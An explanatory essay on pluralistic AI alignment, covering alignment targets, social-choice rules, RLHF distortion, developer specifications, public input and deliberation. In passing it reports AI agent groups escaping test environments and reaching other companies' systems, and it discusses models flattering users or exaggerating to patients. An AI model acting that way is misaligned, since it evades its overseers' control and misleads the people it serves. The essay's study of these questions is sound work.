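Developers don't always need a single answer, because a chatbot can represent several views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways of doing this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) explains them with an invented example about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In the example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access for cars.

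| Target | What the model does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Covers all three positions | Check that people support each position and that none is missing |
| Steerable | Follows a stated view, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility | Check that the answer is faithful to that view |
| Distributional | Gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Compare its shares with the residents' shares |

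The first name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions the public treats as acceptable. Success on one of these targets doesn't imply success on another. A model that lists ten positions may include several that nobody holds, and a model that changes its answer when told the user is elderly may only be repeating a stereotype.

The right choice depends on what the model is for. A resident who wants to understand the debate needs an Overton answer, while a campaigner writing a speech needs a steerable one. Distributional matching suits a researcher who uses the model to estimate survey results. It suits individual users much less, because a resident asking for advice would get one position at random.

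Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both a target and a group of real people to measure it against. Most of the 29 had steerable or distributional targets. Only four had an Overton target, and all four measured it against a population as a whole. The review therefore found no eligible study of whether models cover the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

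The choice of people matters because a model can match a population as a whole while misrepresenting everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani use a hypothetical example with two equal-sized groups and a question with two answers.

| Share choosing the first answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% |

They measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For the whole population it is 0, a perfect match. For Group 1 it is

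$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.8 - 0.2| + |0.2 - 0.8|\right) = 0.6$$

and it is the same for Group 2. A developer who checked only the total would release a model that attributes each group's opinions to the other.

Checking the subgroups would reveal the problem, but small subgroups give unreliable figures. The margin of error for an evenly divided question is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and about 14 with 50. The same cancelling could well happen inside each subgroup, because people vary so much within countries and demographic groups.

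### When one answer has to serve everyone

Some decisions require one policy for everyone. Suppose a forum with an AI moderator has to choose how to handle posts that mock a religion. Policy P leaves them all up, Q hides most of them, and R leaves them up behind a warning. One group makes up 55% of the members and another makes up 45%. The table gives invented scores for how well each policy serves each group.

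| Policy | Larger group (55%) | Smaller group (45%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| R | 8 | 4 | 6.2 | 4 |

Majority rule picks P because the larger group likes it best. The Borda count, which a pooled reward model follows, also picks P. Maximin, which ranks policies by how the worst-off group fares, picks Q. R has the highest average. The four rules don't all pick the same policy, even though they use the same people and preferences and nobody has made a mistake.

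The veil of ignorance doesn't settle which rule is fair either. Rawls thought people behind it would protect the worst off, which favours Q. The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that they would do better to maximise the average, which favours R. Someone with a 55% chance of being in the larger group who chose Q over R would give up 3 points there to gain 1 point in the smaller group. Whether that is prudent or too cautious depends on how they feel about risk.

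Maximin and the average also require the two groups' scores to be comparable. If we halve the smaller group's scores, P has the highest average, and if we multiply them by four, Q does, although neither change affects what any member would choose. If we add 5 to all the smaller group's scores, the worst-off group gets 5 under P, 5 under Q and 8 under R, so maximin switches to R. Majority rule doesn't require comparable scores, because it doesn't count how much people care.

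Letting each member choose a filter would avoid the dilemma. The larger group would get P and the smaller group Q, for scores of 10 and 5. The average would be higher than under R, and the worst-off group would do as well as under Q. This is the best argument for steerable models, but it works only when each person's answer affects only that person. A believer may object to the mockery itself, not just to seeing it, and a filter on their own screen would not address that objection.

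Choosing between P and Q at random would leave both groups worse off than R. If the moderator applied P 55% of the time and Q 45% of the time, matching the share of people who favour each, the larger group would average 7.75 and the smaller group 2.25.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should deliberately choose such rules, who gives feedback, and what form the feedback takes. For example, a language model often writes several nearly identical answers, and under some rules adding copies of an answer can change which answer wins. Social choice theorists have studied which rules avoid this.

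No rule can use information that the feedback lacks. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this matters. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could achieve to the average benefit the method achieves. They assume that each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by $\beta$, which measures how sharply people respond to that difference.

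Suppose $\beta = 10$, and 30% of people get a benefit of 1 from A and 0 from B, while the other 70% get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The first group picks A almost every time, and the second picks it 27% of the time, so A wins 49% of comparisons and B wins 51%. The average benefit is 0.30 for A and 0.07 for B. A developer who trains on these comparisons will choose B, which provides less than a quarter of A's average benefit.

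Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can guarantee a distortion much below $\beta/2$, or about 5 in this case. The best guarantee comes from Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model whose answers are preferred to any other model's at least half the time. RLHF and DPO can have about twice as much distortion, and far more with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. These are worst-case results, and distortion may be much lower on a typical dataset. Distortion also measures only average benefit, so someone who prefers maximin can reject it as a measure.

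### Standards that developers write down

Companies increasingly write down how their models should behave, then train and test the models against that document. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and revised it as recently as August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI handles conflicting wishes with a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The hard rules apply to everyone and are mostly meant to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking. The defaults apply until someone asks for something else.

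Each instruction has a level of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline, from highest to lowest. The model won't help a user make a bomb, because no user can override the rule against it. It will usually insult a user who asks for that for fun, because the default against abuse has less authority. The model can adjust its tone to a user without being asked, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only on explicit instructions, so that it doesn't drift towards whatever the user seems to believe.

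The Model Spec therefore uses different targets for different questions. The hard rules are the same for everyone, and users can change the defaults within those rules. OpenAI says it does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be ruling on morality very broadly. Gabriel has a similar worry about imposing one doctrine. But OpenAI still decides which rules users can't change and what the defaults are, and most users will probably never change a default.

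Anthropic's constitution, a similar document for its Claude models, relies more on the model's judgment. It aims to cultivate "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually" (quoted in Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, 2026). But Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that specific groups of people write such documents, so models trained on them may reflect those people's culture. To test this, Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries differ widely, asking them both directly and as requests for advice.

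Anthropic examined which values its models express in practice. It sampled 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something subjective, spread evenly over three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values the model's responses expressed in each conversation, and the researchers summarised the labels on four scales, such as warmth versus rigour. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

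Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and praised people's ideas. It expressed the most rigour in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic notes that if two people asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, they might get different impressions of how good it was.

The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation in values that remained after the controls. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the labelling model came from the same family as the models studied, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out bias between languages in the labels.

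The constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary by language, and Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable. Some of it may suit local manners. Some may come from having less training data in certain languages, and variation of that kind doesn't help an Arabic speaker who wants a frank assessment of a business plan. The study can't distinguish the two, because it measures what Claude expresses and not what speakers of each language want. A model can also vary in the wrong ways, as in the test by Vicario and colleagues, where the changes between languages didn't preserve the differences between countries' populations.

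### Asking the public

Developers can ask the public to help write the standard, as the moral graph project tried to do. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts on which people might reasonably differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and on average people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

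An average of 80% is hard to interpret. It could mean that everyone agrees with the Spec on four rankings out of five, or that three quarters of people agree 90% of the time and the rest only 50%. In the second case, the Spec would reflect the minority's views no better than a coin toss. The model that did the ranking was itself trained on human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore be with the model's habits rather than with the text.

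OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and, separately, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's own. OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, but didn't ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

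The project deliberately focused on preferences that most participants shared. This is a sensible way to improve a single default, but it leaves out the cases where values vary most. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, since on some questions no default will satisfy everyone. It suggests that it might one day offer several defaults. A third of the participants lived in the United States and all could read English, so even the preferences they shared may not be shared worldwide.

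People can't comment on every rule a company writes, and some decisions depend on technical or confidential information. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI representatives could take part on their behalf. The 746 American participants each tried three ways of dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. In one, they discussed it themselves with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then represented them in a discussion among agents. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

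Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct participation, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure matches the results of a separate questionnaire, but representatives closed only a little over half of the gap in the ratings above. People rated the representatives about as fair as direct participation.

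Anthis and colleagues found that some AI agents had more influence than others when they represented simulated people in 5,947 budget discussions. They varied the instructions each agent received and measured how close the final budget came to what its person wanted. Similarity was 100 minus the total variation distance between the two budgets. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the distance is 20 points and the similarity is 80. Agents had more influence if their person told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence.

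These results weaken the claim that such a procedure is fair. Someone who knew the tricks or could pay for a better model would get more of what they wanted, regardless of how strong their case was or how many people agreed with them. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they haven't tested this. They recommend using the agents to extend human participation, not replace it.

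### Whether deliberation narrows disagreement

Developers could more easily choose which values to align an AI to if people came to agree after talking. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. The participants ranked and criticised the drafts, and the system revised them. The study's 5,734 British participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

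This is good evidence that people can move closer on a particular question, but weaker evidence that their values moved. Two people might both endorse a statement about immigration because each got a concession, and still disagree as much as before about the next question. People may also agree with a statement because it is vague. Anthis and colleagues had this problem when their agents wrote policies in ordinary language. In 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed as soon as the rules allowed, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because money spent on one priority is not available for another, which exposed the disagreements.

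Their trial with real people shows that views changed, but not that they converged. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them. Suppose two people want to spend 20% and 60% on privacy, and each moves by 15 points. They could end up closer together, at 35% and 45%, or further apart, at 5% and 75%. Some change would also happen if people just answered twice, and the trial had no group that did only that. Even in the direct discussion, each participant was talking to AI agents, so the trial couldn't show whether people persuade one another.

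Simulating the whole deliberation would be cheaper still, but a convincing simulation can be misleading. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated discussions with a real deliberative poll, in which citizens receive balanced information and discuss it before answering. It finds that looking like a deliberation, matching the population's views and changing position in response to others are separate properties. A developer who checked only that the agents exchanged polite arguments could miss a failure on the other two. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the language model's own leanings as they debated. Such a group would appear to reach a consensus when it had only returned to the model's original opinions.

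Even when deliberation produces agreement, a chatbot trained on the participants' conclusions would mostly talk to users who had never heard the arguments. Gabriel's test is whether people can endorse the principles, so a developer would need to publish the participants' reasons along with their conclusions and check whether outsiders find the reasons persuasive.

### Preferences that should not count

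All of these procedures take people's views more or less as they are, and some of those views may not deserve to be included. Kazeev and Phan (2026) make this objection in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They cite surveys in which about 30% of adults worldwide think parents must use physical punishment to raise a child properly, and fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say an official is never justified in taking a bribe. They think people often accept bribery because their institutions leave them little choice. An AI that helped everyone adapt to local practice would make those institutions harder to change.

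They propose minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference can override. Beyond those standards, an AI should adapt freely to people, both on matters such as language and manners and on real trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation. They think people already want this on reflection, since hardly anyone asks for an AI that flatters or misleads them, even if they reward one that does.

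One objection is that a floor chosen by experts lacks democratic legitimacy. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often supported unjust discrimination, and that aligning an AI to aggregate preference in practice means aligning it to whoever the developer happened to pay as annotators. They would publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it.

Another reply is that the floor reflects a Western tradition. Defenders of the floor grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but argue that its parts differ in kind from other values because each can be checked against something other than opinion. For example, claims can be checked against the facts, and the competence of advice can be judged by its results.

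This argument works best for accuracy and less well for some of the examples that make a floor attractive. Parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex, so requiring lawfulness doesn't exclude support for either and may even favour it. Kazeev and Phan say they use "lawfulness" to mean predictable rules that apply to everyone, not obedience to every statute. Accuracy helps when a view depends on a false claim, such as that same-sex attraction is an illness. But someone can condemn same-sex relationships without factual error, and an AI could report or follow that view without breaking any of the four requirements. A principle about rights would exclude that view more directly, but the developer would then have to defend the principle to people who reject it, which is the problem Gabriel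 started with.

Kazeev and Phan also argue that fitting an AI to individual users can entrench those users' errors. Repetition makes false claims feel truer, so a chatbot that repeats a user's misconception helps to reinforce it. Personalised models are especially prone to this if they learn to flatter users, because flattery gets good ratings.

Supporters of personalisation can reply that a model should adapt to a user's values without changing the facts it gives them. Suppose two people ask whether to leave their city, and both wrongly believe that crime there is rising. One cares most about safety and the other about living near family. A good chatbot would give them the same crime figures but weigh the considerations differently. A reward model trained only on their ratings can't separate their values from their false belief, because users may give high ratings both to answers that respect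 their priorities and to answers that agree with the belief. The developer needs a separate check on accuracy, or could ask people what they would prefer if the belief turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan consider asking this an improvement but not a full solution, because people's answers may still depend on the belief.

Judging advice by its results instead of by ratings can reward dishonesty. If exaggerating a treatment's chances of success makes patients more likely to finish it, a model trained on patients' health will learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan therefore don't allow the model to trade honesty for better outcomes.

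### Whether aiming comes first

Some alignment researchers think the choice of target is a distraction for now. In the LessWrong forum discussion *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, one contributor argues that understanding how minds work and how to direct them at any goal at all is "basically the whole problem". The contributor compares debates about values to a committee discussing the colour of a nuclear plant's bicycle shed because more people have opinions about paint than understand reactors. On this view, keeping the phrase "human values" vague is useful because it lets people work on the harder problem.

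Recent events give this argument some support. Anthis and colleagues mention incidents in which groups of AI agents escaped their test environments and gained access to other companies' internal systems. No majority vote, moral graph or constitution had prescribed this behaviour. A fair standard is of little use if the model doesn't follow it, and OpenAI says that training can teach its models behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec.

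Another contributor replied that deliberate vagueness hurts discussion because readers won't know it is deliberate, and suggested "alignment target" or "developer's goal" instead. The first contributor largely agreed, but wanted to keep a vague word for how people's values work in general, because nobody understands this well yet.

Gabriel argues that if developers want to be able to choose among many sets of values later, they may have to design for that from the start, because the way they build a system may limit which values it can hold. This challenges what Gabriel calls the "simple thesis", the idea that developers can solve the technical problem first and load in any values later. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system to maximise a total reward, which suits theories on which we should maximise a total, such as happiness. It suits rights less well, because a right forbids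 certain acts even when they would raise the total. A single reward number also can't represent someone who is torn between options that have no common measure.

The two problems also arise at different times. Aiming may well matter most for a future system that acts on its own and resists correction. But people already ask chatbots about abortion, religion and whether to leave their parents for a job, and every answer follows some standard. A developer who postpones choosing that standard still trains the model on annotators' ratings, so their preferences and the default method of combining them become the standard in the meantime.
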